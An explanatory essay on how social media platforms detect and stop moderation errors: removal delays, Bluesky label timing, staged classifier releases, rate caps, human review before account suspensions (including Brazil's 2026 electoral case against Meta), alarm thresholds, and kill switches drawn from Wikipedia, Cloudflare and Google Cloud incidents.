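Delays for illegal content in Europe are far longer than a day. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the platforms' own reports for 2024 to the same EU database to estimate average delays of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Even on YouTube, where interest lasts longest of the five, 286 days is more than thirty half-lives. Most of the YouTube cases were copyright violations, though, and the average for hate speech there was 12 days.

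Truong and colleagues simulated the effect of removal delays in a network of about 10,000 accounts in which people post, reshare and scroll. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it prevented 95–100% of the spread of illegal content. With an average delay of one day, removal cut the number of people reached by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made practically no difference.

That 60% is much more optimistic than the 21–30% on Facebook or the 29% for #climatescam. One reason is that Truong and colleagues vary the delay. If the average is one day, more than a fifth of the posts disappear within six hours, while Schneider and Rizoiu leave every post up for exactly 24 hours. The simulation also removes a post and its reshared copies from every feed at once, and it assumes that illegal posts are no more engaging than legal ones. The Facebook figures are probably a better guide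 to what removal after a day achieves, although they come from news pages.

The audit also shows where the time goes. Platforms reported a median response of under 24 hours once somebody had notified them, so Truong and colleagues infer that much of the long delay occurs before anyone flags the post. As on the invented platform, noticing takes far longer than deciding. They point out that a legal deadline, which starts at notification, cannot shorten that wait. (The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline anyway, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as its current limit.)

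### Seconds for software, days for people

Researchers can measure both designs on one platform, Bluesky, because the social network publishes its moderation actions as a data stream. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 10.7 million labels that Bluesky's default moderation service applied to posts in 2025, and measured how long Bluesky took to withdraw labels. A label can hide a post, put a warning in front of it or only describe it.

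| Label | Median time from posting to label | Median time from posting to withdrawal, if Bluesky withdrew it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1.7 seconds | 44–47 days |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 1.5 days |
| Sexual | 6.2 seconds | 3.4 days |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 21 hours |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 12–15 days |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 12–15 days |

Pornography, by far the most common label, took a median of 5.5 seconds, while threats took 10.8 days. Outright removals took 8.5 hours, but most of the removed posts were duplicates, so a few bursts of copied posts may largely determine that figure.

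Delay is only a proxy for human involvement, because the data stream doesn't show whether a person or software applied a label. Bluesky's transparency report confirms that people apply the labels for threats, rudeness and intolerance, which arrive far later than the fast labels, most of which software applies. If Bluesky posts lose their audience about as quickly as Facebook posts do, nearly everyone who will see a threat has seen it by the time it is labeled.

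The faster, automated labels were not obviously less accurate than the manual ones. Singh and colleagues reviewed a sample of labelled posts and agreed that the post was harmful for 90% of the automated labels and 76% of the manual ones. This doesn't show that software judges better than people, because the manual labels cover harder questions and many of the posts were replies, which the researchers read without the surrounding conversation.

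Both designs missed harmful posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6. All six were among the ten posts in categories that software handles. Bluesky had labelled none of the other 17, probably because moderators mostly see posts that somebody reports. The sample is small, but it illustrates that a reactive design can miss posts that nobody reports, and a preventive design finds only what its rules cover. Bluesky's published rules use 16 of the 128 scores that its image classifier returns. In a separate test, the researchers found 36 harmful image posts that the automated system had missed. For 14 of them, the only high scores were ones that the rules don't use.

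### Restraining speech before anyone has judged it

Lawyers call a ban on speech before publication a prior restraint, and many legal systems treat it with particular suspicion. An upload filter similarly blocks a post before anyone has decided whether it broke a rule, and that review may never happen. In *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, Llansó (2020) argues that better software cannot fix this, because the order of events is wrong however rarely the filter errs.

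European law gives accuracy more weight. In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Poland's challenge to a copyright directive that in practice makes large platforms filter uploads. But the court also held that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content, and so might block lawful posts, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. A platform that cannot measure its filter's errors will struggle to show that it meets this standard.

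Errors of this kind are easy to find. Among the posts that Bluesky had labelled as self-harm, Singh and colleagues found a group that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. The people who posted it were protesting against the erasure of slavery from public history. A person reading the text would probably have understood this, but the labelling is largely automatic and the software acts on the image.

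Meta's 2025 changes offer a rough test of what happens when a platform does less prevention. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports, from Meta's own figures, that mistaken takedowns fell by half, total removals fell by as much as 50%, and Meta acted on less content before users reported it. If errors and removals both halve, each removal is as likely to be wrong as before, so the software had not necessarily become more accurate. The critics' stronger point is that the amount of violating content stayed largely unchanged in most areas. This suggests that many earlier removals had achieved little, although a platform-wide average can hide serious harm to a few people.

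The objection does not apply to preventive mechanisms that act on software. Limiting a new classifier to 5% of traffic at first does not stop anyone from speaking. A reactive system under time pressure, however, can have the same problem as a filter. Truong and colleagues recount that France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content, partly because platforms would have had to decide before a judge could.

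The best defense of filters and holds is that a platform can undo them. If it holds an innocent post for an hour, the author loses only an hour, but if it publishes a stolen intimate picture for an hour, it cannot make people forget what they saw. It is reasonable to risk the repairable mistake to avoid the irreparable one, even if the repairable one is somewhat more likely. Truong and colleagues similarly recommend removing only obvious cases at once and reducing the visibility of doubtful ones until somebody has assessed them.

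This reply depends on how quickly the platform undoes its mistakes, and Bluesky was often slow to withdraw spam labels, which hide a post by default. Its software typically applies the label in under two seconds, but the median withdrawal came more than six weeks after posting. That median excludes any mistaken labels that Bluesky never withdrew. Restoring a post after six weeks puts it back on the author's page, but hardly anyone will read it there.

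A hold before publication can do better, because the post is still new to readers when the platform releases it. But a long hold on a timely post amounts to removal, so a hold is usefully reversible only if it ends while people still want to read the post. The platform should tell the author about the hold at once and set a time limit that suits the content. For most posts, if no reviewer has decided by then, the software should publish the post automatically, so that a long queue cannot turn a temporary hold into a ban.

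## Setting checks, alarms and automatic stops

A platform can keep its holds and halts short only if it catches its own mistakes early. A new classifier, rule or bank entry goes through several steps before it can do much damage, and engineers can put a check at each one. Some faults will pass every check, so the platform also needs alarms, and sometimes a rule that stops the software before anyone has read the alarm.

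### Checks on a new version

A new version of a classifier first goes through a trial run, in which it scores live posts while the old version continues to make the decisions. Staff can compare the two versions' decisions without the new one removing any posts.

Suppose that on the invented platform the old and new versions would each remove 100,000 posts a day, and 96,000 of those posts are the same. Comparing the totals would show no difference, but reviewers can ignore the posts on which the versions agree and check 200 of the 4,000 that only the new version would remove and 200 of the 4,000 that only the old one removes. If 60 posts in the first sample and 20 in the second are innocent, the new version would wrongly remove about 1,200 posts a day that now stay up and leave up about 400 innocent posts that now come down. From 400 decisions, reviewers would learn that the new version makes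 about 800 more wrongful removals a day, which raises the share of removals that are wrongful from 3% to 3.8%.

A trial run can't show how people will react to the new version, because nobody has experienced it yet. Spammers haven't adapted to it, and no wrongly punished user has appealed.

A staged release partly fills that gap. The new version makes the real decisions for perhaps 1% of posts, then 5%, then 25%, then all of them. How long it should stay at each stage depends on how many of its decisions reviewers can check. At 5%, it removes about 208 posts an hour. If reviewers took half of their hourly sample of 200 from that group, they would check 1,000 of its removals in ten hours. They would expect about 30 wrongful removals if the new version is as good as the old one and about 60 if it errs twice as often, a difference they would easily notice. But a version that errs in 3.5% of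 cases would produce about 35, which can't be reliably distinguished from 30 in a sample that size. Reviewers would need at least four days to detect such a small difference.

Engineers also have to decide whose posts an update is applied to first. Starting with a small country is convenient, but its users then suffer most of the errors from every bad update. Random selection is fairer, but a language with few posts will hardly appear in the sample, so reviewers should take extra posts from such languages, where errors are likely. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that Meta employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian said the automated systems misread context especially in languages other than English.

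### Caps and delays

Once a version is fully in use, a cap limits how many actions it can take in an hour. The invented platform removes about 4,170 posts an hour, so engineers might set the cap at 6,000 to allow for busy evenings. If a runaway rule flagged 50,000 posts in an hour, the system would remove at most 6,000 of them, hold the rest and alert somebody.

Caps on individual rules are more useful than a cap on total removals. If a rule that normally removes 40 posts an hour suddenly removes 1,500, the total rises only to about 5,630 and stays under the limit. A cap of 120 for that rule would stop it within five minutes.

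Attacks also increase removals, however. When spammers flood the platform, a cap on spam removals would protect them, so the spam limit should only alert staff. The platform shouldn't cap the blocking of known child abuse material, though it can cap the account suspensions that follow from matches.

Irreversible actions need a delay. A platform that hides a post can bring it back, but not if it has deleted the file. Keeping hidden material for 30 days before deletion costs little where the law allows it, and it leaves time for even a slow alarm to go off. Strikes deserve a delay too, because otherwise software can disable an account before the owner has read the first notice. If strikes counted only after two days, a burst of mistakes in the morning could not close an account by the afternoon. (The platform would need exceptions, for example for accounts that threaten people.)

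Some actions cause immediate harm. If a platform suspends a campaign's account on the day of a demonstration, the organisers lose hours they cannot recover. A person has to check such actions before the system takes them.

### A human check before severe actions

A person cannot check everything, so somebody has to define "severe" narrowly. Suppose the invented platform's software proposes 1,000 account suspensions a day, and each takes as long to review as three ordinary decisions because the reviewer has to read the account's history. Staff have spare time for 5,200 ordinary decisions, and the suspensions would take as long as 3,000, so staff could review them all but not much more. The employees in Infobae's report said that Meta had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, which makes such checks harder to staff.

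In Brazil's presidential election of October 2026, a court ordered a platform to introduce such a check. On 23 September, Meta's systems had disabled the advertising account of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign, which Meta told the Superior Electoral Court was an error. According to Estado de Minas' *Após ação de Lula, Meta remove sete perfis irregulares* (2026), Meta said the account was suspended for just over an hour on suspicion of imitating a government social programme.

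The campaign accused Meta of favouring Lula's opponent, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. On 10 October Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta to preserve its moderation logs, as Exame's *TSE dá 48h para dona do Instagram explicar suposta redução de alcance* (2026) reports. He also ordered Meta to list every restriction on Lula's official profiles since 16 August, with the time, the grounds and whether a person or software had imposed it.

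Five days later Bellizze went much further, ordering Meta to treat both campaigns equally and not to block their ad accounts or restrict their sponsored posts without human review. If software imposed a restriction, Meta had two hours to reassess it and justify it to the court. The fine for disobeying was 500,000 reais a day, about $98,000. But Bellizze found too little evidence to conclude that Meta had interfered on purpose, according to Correio Braziliense's *TSE proíbe Meta de limitar alcance de Lula e Flávio* (2026).

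Meta objected that prior human review would abruptly change how its platforms work and could delay every campaign's advertisements. On 19 October the court ruled that Meta had not shown it was complying. The court doubled the daily fine and gave Meta 24 hours to prove equal treatment, as The Straits Times' *Meta has 24 hours to prove equal treatment of Lula, Bolsonaro* reports.

The next day Meta filed nine pages listing 17 measures. It said it had introduced prior human review of both campaigns' ad accounts. CNA reports that Meta also said staff were reviewing any automated restriction on those accounts within two hours, and would do so until the runoff on 25 October. According to AP, Meta again denied any bias or intentional interference and blamed technical limitations for the incidents.

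The electoral prosecutors doubted much of this and told the court that Meta had not proved compliance with five of the court's orders. According to Exame's *MP diz ao TSE que Meta não comprovou medidas sobre posts políticos* (2026), one complaint was that a table in Meta's evidence cited the same documents for different orders without showing what the company had done, when, or how widely.

The prosecutors also doubted that the errors were random, arguing that a random fault is less believable when the errors depend on the candidate. Último Segundo's *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE* (2026) gives an example in which Meta's translation tool turned comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into comments calling him a future president. Their argument is fair, but a fault can affect one candidate more than another without anyone intending it. The Portuguese words *presidiário*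 (prisoner) and *presidente* (president) look alike, and a poor translation tool might well confuse them. A test with the same sentences about Lula would have been informative.

Lula won the runoff, and in November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais. According to TNOnline's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões de isonomia*, the court found that Meta had neither reported any further restrictions imposed by its software before the runoff ended nor declared that there were none. So the public doesn't know whether any case arose for the two-hour review, or whether the review worked.

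The prior review promised in Meta's filing is also much more valuable than the two-hour limit. The September suspension lasted just over an hour, so Meta could have repeated it without exceeding the limit. Only prior review would have prevented it. Two hours is a reasonable fallback for an ordinary advertiser, but it is a long time on the last day of a campaign.

### Who gets the extra check

Meta has for years run a similar check for selected users, called cross-check. If Meta's first assessment is that a listed user's post breaks a rule, the post stays up until staff have looked at it again, whereas most people's posts would come down immediately. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* quotes Meta's defence that the programme double-checks cases where a mistake is more likely or would be especially severe.

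The obvious objection is that this protects prominent users. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s cross-check program* found that Meta chose the users largely for business reasons, while journalists and civil society groups had no clear way to join them. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average. Most of a Facebook post's audience sees it long before then, so the programme let some rule-breaking posts reach most of their audience. The Board recommended hiding severe violations during the extra review. It also found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, even though the programme's purpose is accuracy.

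The Board made 32 recommendations. According to a March 2023 update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021), Meta would adopt 11 fully and 15 partly, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five. One of those five was a public application process, which Meta rejected because bad actors could exploit it.

In October 2026, after Meta suspended the No Kings coalition's account, the Board seemed to argue the other way. It said the coalition should have been in cross-check, which would probably have prevented the error, according to The National. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and Wallace reports that the administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and a day later blamed an automated tool that read profiles and posts.

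These positions are compatible, since the Board had objected mainly to who was on the list and how long the review took. But the case shows that any list depends on somebody thinking of the right names beforehand. It would be better to base the check on what the software is about to do. A person should look first if it is about to suspend an account that a million people have viewed that day, or one that is organising an event that afternoon, whoever owns the account. Meta moved closer to this in late 2021, when it extended cross-check to some posts based on their content. Reach is a crude measure of harm, though. A shop with 300 customers can lose its whole income through a suspension that hardly anyone else notices, so a fair rule would also cover accounts that people depend on for their living.

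### Alarm signals and how late they arrive

Alarms matter most for ordinary removals, which are too numerous for a prior check.

| Signal | When it usually arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: far more or fewer removals than at the same hour last week | Within minutes | Faults that change which posts the software removes, but not how many |
| A burst of user complaints | Within minutes to hours | People who don't notice, or don't know where to complain |
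| Re-review of a random sample of removals | After an hour or more, plus any queue | Faults in a small rule or a rare language |
| Share of appeals that reviewers uphold | After days | Harmful posts that stay up |

The fastest signals are the least informative about whether the software's decisions are correct. In the faulty update considered earlier, the share of wrongful removals rose from 3% to 30% while the number of removals stayed the same, so a volume alarm would not have gone off.

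Appeals, by contrast, give a slow but strong signal, even for a modest fault. Suppose one in ten people appeal when the platform wrongly removes their post, and one in a hundred when it was right. On a normal day that makes 300 justified appeals and 970 unjustified ones, so careful reviewers would uphold about 24%. If the error share doubled to 6%, they would uphold 39%, and at 30% they would uphold 81%. But users have to notice the removal, decide to appeal and wait for an answer, and some never get one. Infobae cites figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which found a documented reply in only 98 of the 296 cases where users reported appealing.

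Sampled re-review is the most useful alarm because it measures errors directly and doesn't depend on users. After the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta continuously analyse a representative sample of automated removals. According to the Board, Meta either reported doing this or described it as existing work, but published nothing to demonstrate it.

### A fault that nobody complained about

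All four signals in the table concern removals. They can miss a fault that makes the software too lenient, because people don't complain when the platform leaves up content of theirs that it should have removed.

Facebook had such a fault in its ranking system. Engineers introduced it in 2019, but it had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when they saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed was distributing posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation when it should have demoted them, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which drew on an internal report, says the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the bug on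 11 March 2022.

The fault went unnoticed for about two years, then was visible but unexplained for about five months (rounded up to six in the headline). Its size is disputed. The internal report estimated that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential risks. This does not mean that half of all views showed harmful posts. Meta said it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with small and temporary effects. Carpenter (2022) points out in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* that the company offered no data for its claim that only a very small number of posts were eligible for demotion.

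The bug did not affect removals, so alarms on removals would not have caught it. A better test for this kind of fault is for staff to plant posts, visible only to them, that the system should demote or remove, and check every hour that it does. Reviewers should also sample posts that the software left alone. A lack of reported problems doesn't show that the system is working, even for harsher errors. At Discord, a chat service, mistaken bans went unnoticed for two months.

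### Wikipedia's automatic stop

Unlike an alarm, an automatic stop doesn't need a person to act on it. Wikipedia has a well-documented example. Volunteers there write edit filters, rules that warn an editor, prevent an edit or block an account when an edit matches a pattern. A careless rule could block almost everyone, so the software monitors each filter for a day after someone changes it.

In MediaWiki's *Extension:AbuseFilter*, the stop applies by default if a filter has matched more than 2 edits, these make up more than 5% of the recent actions that the software checked, and someone edited the filter within the last day (86,400 seconds). The source code in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* confirms that all three conditions must hold. After a stop, the filter can't block accounts or take away their rights until a person edits it.

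Watching only recently changed filters is sensible because most faults come from changes. An old filter that suddenly matches many edits may be responding to a wave of vandalism. But the rule measures how often a filter matches rather than how often it is wrong, so a good new filter can also trip it.

The minimum of 2 makes this more likely, because early in a counting period three matches among fewer than 60 actions are enough. In *Emergency disable action count may be too low*, a discussion on Phabricator, Wikimedia's bug tracker, one administrator reported raising the minimum to 10 after running into this problem. English Wikipedia had raised its minimum to 25 by 2015.

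A more serious weakness is that the stop prevents a filter from blocking people but still lets it reject their edits. In 2017 a badly written filter on the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia matched 12% of actions. The software triggered the stop and displayed a warning that it had disabled the filter. But users with fewer than 500 edits still couldn't edit anything, and this had been going on for three weeks, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Automatically disabled AbuseFilter rule is not really disabled* (2017).

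The designers had classed rejection as a safe action, which is true for a single edit but not for every edit by every newcomer. The warning made things worse because anyone who believed it would have looked for the problem elsewhere. The current version notifies the person who last edited the filter, but in Wikimedia Phabricator's *'High rate of matches' notification is confusingly worded*, an experienced user had to read the message several times and still wasn't sure what it meant. An automatic stop should state exactly what it has switched off and what is still running.

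### Choosing the limit

For the invented platform, counting wrongful removals is a better check than counting matches. Its reviewers normally find about 6 in their hourly sample of 200. Suppose the platform halts the automation when they find 14 in one hour.

Chance alone will sometimes produce 14. If each removal in the sample has an independent 3% chance of being wrongful, the number follows a binomial distribution:

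P(14 or more) = Σ C(200, *k*) × 0.03^*k* × 0.97^(200 − *k*), for *k* from 14 to 200

This comes to 0.31% an hour, or about one false stop every 13 days (27 a year). The posts held during even a one-hour halt give reviewers 19 hours of extra work, so this limit makes sense only if the stop is narrow, such as a hold on the rule that produced most of the errors.

If the error share doubles to 6%, reviewers would find an average of 12 wrongful removals an hour, with a 32% chance of finding at least 14. The platform would catch the rise after 3.2 hours on average, after making about 400 extra wrongful removals. If the share jumps to 30%, reviewers would find an average of 60 an hour, or about one a minute, and would almost certainly pass the limit in the first hour. Software that compares the running count with the limit after every review would stop the fault in about 15 minutes. Under the delay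 formula, stopping without waiting two hours for staff to decide would prevent another 2,250 wrongful removals.

A higher limit reduces false stops but makes the alarm much slower to detect moderate faults. A limit of 17 would cause slightly more than one false stop a year but would take 11 hours to detect a doubling.

Small rises are the hardest. At 4% reviewers expect 8 errors an hour instead of 6, and any single hour looks normal. The evidence is in the run of slightly bad hours, which a fixed limit ignores because it starts from zero every hour. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control, keeps a running total instead:

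new total = old total + wrongful removals found this hour − 8, but never below 0

The platform stops the automation when the total reaches 8. In normal hours the reviewers find about 6, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If they find 9, 12 and 11 in three consecutive hours, the total goes to 1, then 5, then 8, and the automation stops, even though no single hour reached 14.

| Share of removals that are wrongful | Stop at 14 in one hour | Stop at 17 in one hour | Cumulative sum reaches 8 |
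|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (normal, so every stop is false) | Every 13 days | Every 320 days | Every 16 days |
| 4% | 32 hours | 14 days | 15 hours |
| 6% | 3.2 hours | 11 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 30% | First hour | First hour | First hour |

The cumulative sum catches the smallest rise in half the time and still produces slightly fewer false stops than the limit of 14. It is no harder to operate, since a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic.

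Real false-stop rates would probably be higher than these, because errors come in clusters (a hundred people may post the same misjudged picture) and the normal share may drift over the week. A sensible platform would run the alarm for a month and count how often it goes off before letting it stop the software. The times also assume that reviewers check removals promptly. If the sample waits a day in the queue, every alarm comes a day later.

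A single running total for the whole platform can hide a serious fault in a small part of it. If a rule that accounts for 1% of removals starts getting every decision wrong, the overall share of wrongful removals rises only to about 4%. With the limit of 14, it would take more than a day to catch this, and the rule would remove about 1,300 innocent posts in the meantime. Two of the 200 posts in each hour's sample come from that rule, and both would be wrongful removals, so a separate running total for each rule would expose the fault within a few hours.

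### When people set off the alarm on purpose

Users can also trip an alarm deliberately. A group that dislikes a rule might organise thousands of complaints or appeals against its enforcement, in the hope that the platform will switch it off. If complaints alone can trigger an automatic stop, anyone with enough accounts can turn off moderation, perhaps just before posting what the rule forbids.

Complaints are often the first sign of a real fault, and the people who coordinate them may be right, so the platform should use a burst of complaints to decide where to look. Reviewers draw an extra random sample of, say, 200 posts from all recent removals under the disputed rule, whether or not anyone complained about them, and they don't see which posts attracted complaints. If the rule still errs in 3% of cases, they will find 14 or more wrongful removals only about once in 320 such checks, however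 many people complained. If the rule has broken down and errs in 30% of cases, they will almost certainly find far more than 14.

Organised users could still influence the sample by flooding the platform with posts that the rule is known to misjudge, though this takes more effort than complaining and reveals a real weakness in the rule. To limit this, reviewers can count near-identical posts as one and take at most a few from any group of linked accounts. Each extra sample uses nearly an hour of the staff's spare capacity, so someone who triggers one every hour could exhaust the reviewers without stopping the software. The platform should therefore limit how many extra samples complaints can trigger in a day and rely on the regular hourly sample once that limit is reached.

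## Building and testing the stop control

An order to halt, whether from a person or an automatic stop, takes full effect only when it reaches every server that removes posts. Google once avoided a major outage only because the engineer who had submitted a bad change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread. As a more dependable safeguard, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recommend in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* that every service have a "big red button", a simple action chosen in advance that reverses or shuts down whatever is causing the trouble.

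### From the button to the last server

Suppose 500 servers on the invented platform share the work of removing posts. A fraud rule starts removing charity appeals, and the incident lead decides to halt the rule.

The lead logs in to the stop control, which checks that they have permission to halt the rule. They select the rule and the languages, give a reason and set an expiry date. The control then changes one stored setting from "run" to "halt" and gives it a higher version number. Nobody has to alter or reinstall any software. Each server fetches the current settings every five seconds, so the halt normally reaches all of them within that time.

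The servers should check the setting immediately before each removal. Large systems often put decisions in a queue for programs called workers to carry out. If the software checked only when a classifier flagged a post, a halt would not affect decisions already in the queue. With ten minutes of work waiting, about 700 removals would still go through after a full halt.

A worker that checks at the right moment could look like this:

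```
for each action in the queue:
    setting = read_setting(action.rule, action.language)

    if setting is missing or last_refresh was over 30 seconds ago:
        mode = "halt"
        reason = "setting unreadable"
    else:
        mode = setting.mode                  # "run" or "halt"
        reason = setting.version

    if mode == "run":
        result = carry_out(action)
    else:
        result = apply_safe_state(action)    # chosen beforehand for each kind of content

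    record(time, server, action.id, mode, reason, result)
```

The worker removes a post only if the setting reads "run", so a garbled value also leads to the safe state. Each server needs its own copy of the list of safe states, because a server that has lost its connection can't request one. Each server should also write records to its own disk first, so that a failure of the central log doesn't delay the halt.

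The 30-second limit is a compromise. A much shorter limit would halt removals whenever the connection dropped briefly, while a longer one would let a disconnected server keep removing posts for longer after a halt.

When the rule restarts, the workers shouldn't carry out the decisions they set aside, since the faulty rule produced them. The repaired rule has to evaluate those posts again.

Finally, the lead needs to know that the halt has happened. Each server reports the version of the setting it is using, and the control compares these reports with a list of every server that should exist. Counting only the servers that reply would miss a disconnected one. If one server in 500 ignored a full halt, it would keep removing about 200 posts a day. *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, describes a similar comparison that Google makes for its own machines. Each machine keeps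 a list of its files with a checksum for each, and a central service looks for differences from the intended list.

### Six design rules

| Design rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The stop control doesn't depend on the moderation software | The fault that makes a halt necessary also blocks the halt |
| Each halt can cover a single rule or language | Staff hesitate to press the button, or switch off far more than is broken |
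| Every halt has an expiry date | Everyone forgets that a rule is off |
| A halt needs no new software release | Errors continue while engineers build and install a new version |
| Repeating a command is harmless | A second press restarts the function or widens the halt |
| Access survives a login outage | The people who could stop the fault can't get in |

Designers can easily overlook repeated commands. If the button switches between "halt" and "run", an impatient lead who presses it twice turns the faulty rule back on. The command should therefore specify the state to set, and servers should ignore any command with an older version number than the one they have.

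Google's *Emergency Response* describes a repeated command that did much more damage. During a routine test, the company's automation received two requests in a row to shut down the same small group of servers. On the second request, the software looked up a list of machines, got an empty list, and treated it as "all machines". It began wiping the disks in every such group worldwide. Engineers disabled all of the team's automation to limit the damage and moved users' traffic elsewhere within an hour, but restoring most of the capacity took three days. A stop control should reject a command with an empty scope and ask the user what they meant.

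A pause can be set to end by itself on its expiry date, though for a fault the date only triggers a reminder. Joyner and colleagues warn against making recovery depend on the time of day, because clocks on different machines may disagree. It is therefore safer for the stop control to end the pause by sending a new setting than for 500 servers to each check the date against their own clocks.

The rule about logins comes from experience. In another incident in *Emergency Response*, Google changed a system that protects its services from abuse, and nearly all of its public services began crashing at once. Many internal tools on the same infrastructure also failed. Some engineers went to secure rooms with a backup connection. The engineer responsible for the change reversed it within five minutes, partly because they happened to be reading chat channels where colleagues were complaining. In a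 separate outage in 2017, a login failure affected 350 million users. Walcer and colleagues recall that the response teams had expected to coordinate over Google's own chat and video services.

Emergency logins can't rely on the company's usual sign-in system. According to Joyner and colleagues, they also have to stay valid for longer than any likely outage, even though short-lived credentials are more secure. Google Cloud advises customers to set up last-resort access before taking the other precautions it recommends against outages.

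Keeping the stop control independent can make it harder to keep in working order. Joyner and colleagues recommend running the ordinary release system at maximum speed in emergencies, because an untested emergency system is unlikely to work. But the ordinary system can fail along with everything else, and they accept that responders may then need special access. A platform can keep the stop control both independent and working by building it on separate servers and using it every week for routine pauses.

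### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. Its firewall checks each request against sets of rules. Most rules block, log or skip a request, but an "execute" rule runs another set of rules.

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle one of their changes, and they didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch (Cloudflare, 2025). The tool ran through an "execute" rule. Staff had used the kill switch several times before and followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule of this type.

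The switch correctly skipped the second set of rules. A later piece of code tried to read the results of that set, which did not exist, and failed, so affected websites returned an error instead of their pages. The bug had gone unnoticed for many years. It affected only customers still using the older version of Cloudflare's software with a particular set of rules, but they accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

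The outage lasted about 25 minutes. The change reached the whole network within about a minute, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident two minutes later. They reversed the change 21 minutes after that, and traffic recovered within another minute. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the company's own security systems slowed the response by keeping staff from the tools they needed.

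Cloudflare was still recovering from a worse outage on 18 November. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a database change had doubled the size of a file used by a bot-detection classifier. The file then exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software that carried customers' traffic. The main disruption lasted about three hours, partly because the company at first suspected an attack.

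On an older version of the software, the classifier kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have wrongly turned away many real people. Staff ended the outage by stopping distribution of new files and restoring an old one. Prince promised several improvements, including more kill switches. An existing kill switch set off the December outage seventeen days later.

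Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because every system eventually behaves in ways its designers didn't expect, and operators are then better off with more ways to change it while it runs. This is a good argument for having kill switches, but it also means that they have to work in situations nobody has tried.

In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most changes to settings now go out gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if measurements look abnormal. If a server can't read a new configuration, it uses the last one that worked. The company also created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and practised with more than 200 people on 7 April. The programme also aimed to replace manual steps with automated ones, but Cloudflare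 (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to one such change.

Two of these remedies need adapting for a stop control. Using the last good setting is sensible for a classifier's configuration, but the last setting before a halt is "run", so a worker that relied on it could miss the halt. The worker above therefore accepts an old copy for only 30 seconds.

Gradual release is also awkward, because errors continue while the stop spreads. But a short trial lets few errors through. Suppose the invented platform has the faulty update that makes 1,250 wrongful removals an hour, and staff first halt removals on a tenth of the servers for three minutes. The stop would act on about 21 removals on those 50 servers, enough to reveal a crash like Cloudflare's. The other 450 would make about 56 wrongful removals during the trial. That is acceptable if staff have never used the stop on this type of rule.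 If they tested it the night before, they can halt all the servers at once.

### Google Cloud's red button

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in a system that checks whether each request from a customer's software is authorised and within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report.

On 29 May Google added new code for quota checks and released it region by region. The fault didn't show up during the release because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. The code came with a "red button" that could turn that part off. But it had no feature flag, a setting that keeps new code inactive until engineers enable it, first for internal projects and then gradually for everyone else. Google says a flag would have let it catch the problem before customers were affected.

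Two weeks later, someone entered a policy with blank fields. The system copied it around the world within seconds, and the quota software crashed in every region.

| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
| 25 minutes | The button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions began to recover |
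| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public report, late because the outage had also hit its status page |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large region us-central1 recovered fully |

Engineers needed ten minutes to find the cause and another thirty to make the button take effect everywhere, so the stop accounted for three quarters of the delay. On the hypothetical platform, where staff took two days to notice a fault, a half-hour stop barely mattered. Google's report doesn't explain why a button that already existed took 15 minutes to prepare.

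The slow recovery of us-central1 had a different cause. When the quota software restarted there, so many copies contacted the same database at once that they overloaded it, and engineers had to slow the restarts. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard after the main repair.

### What carries over to moderation

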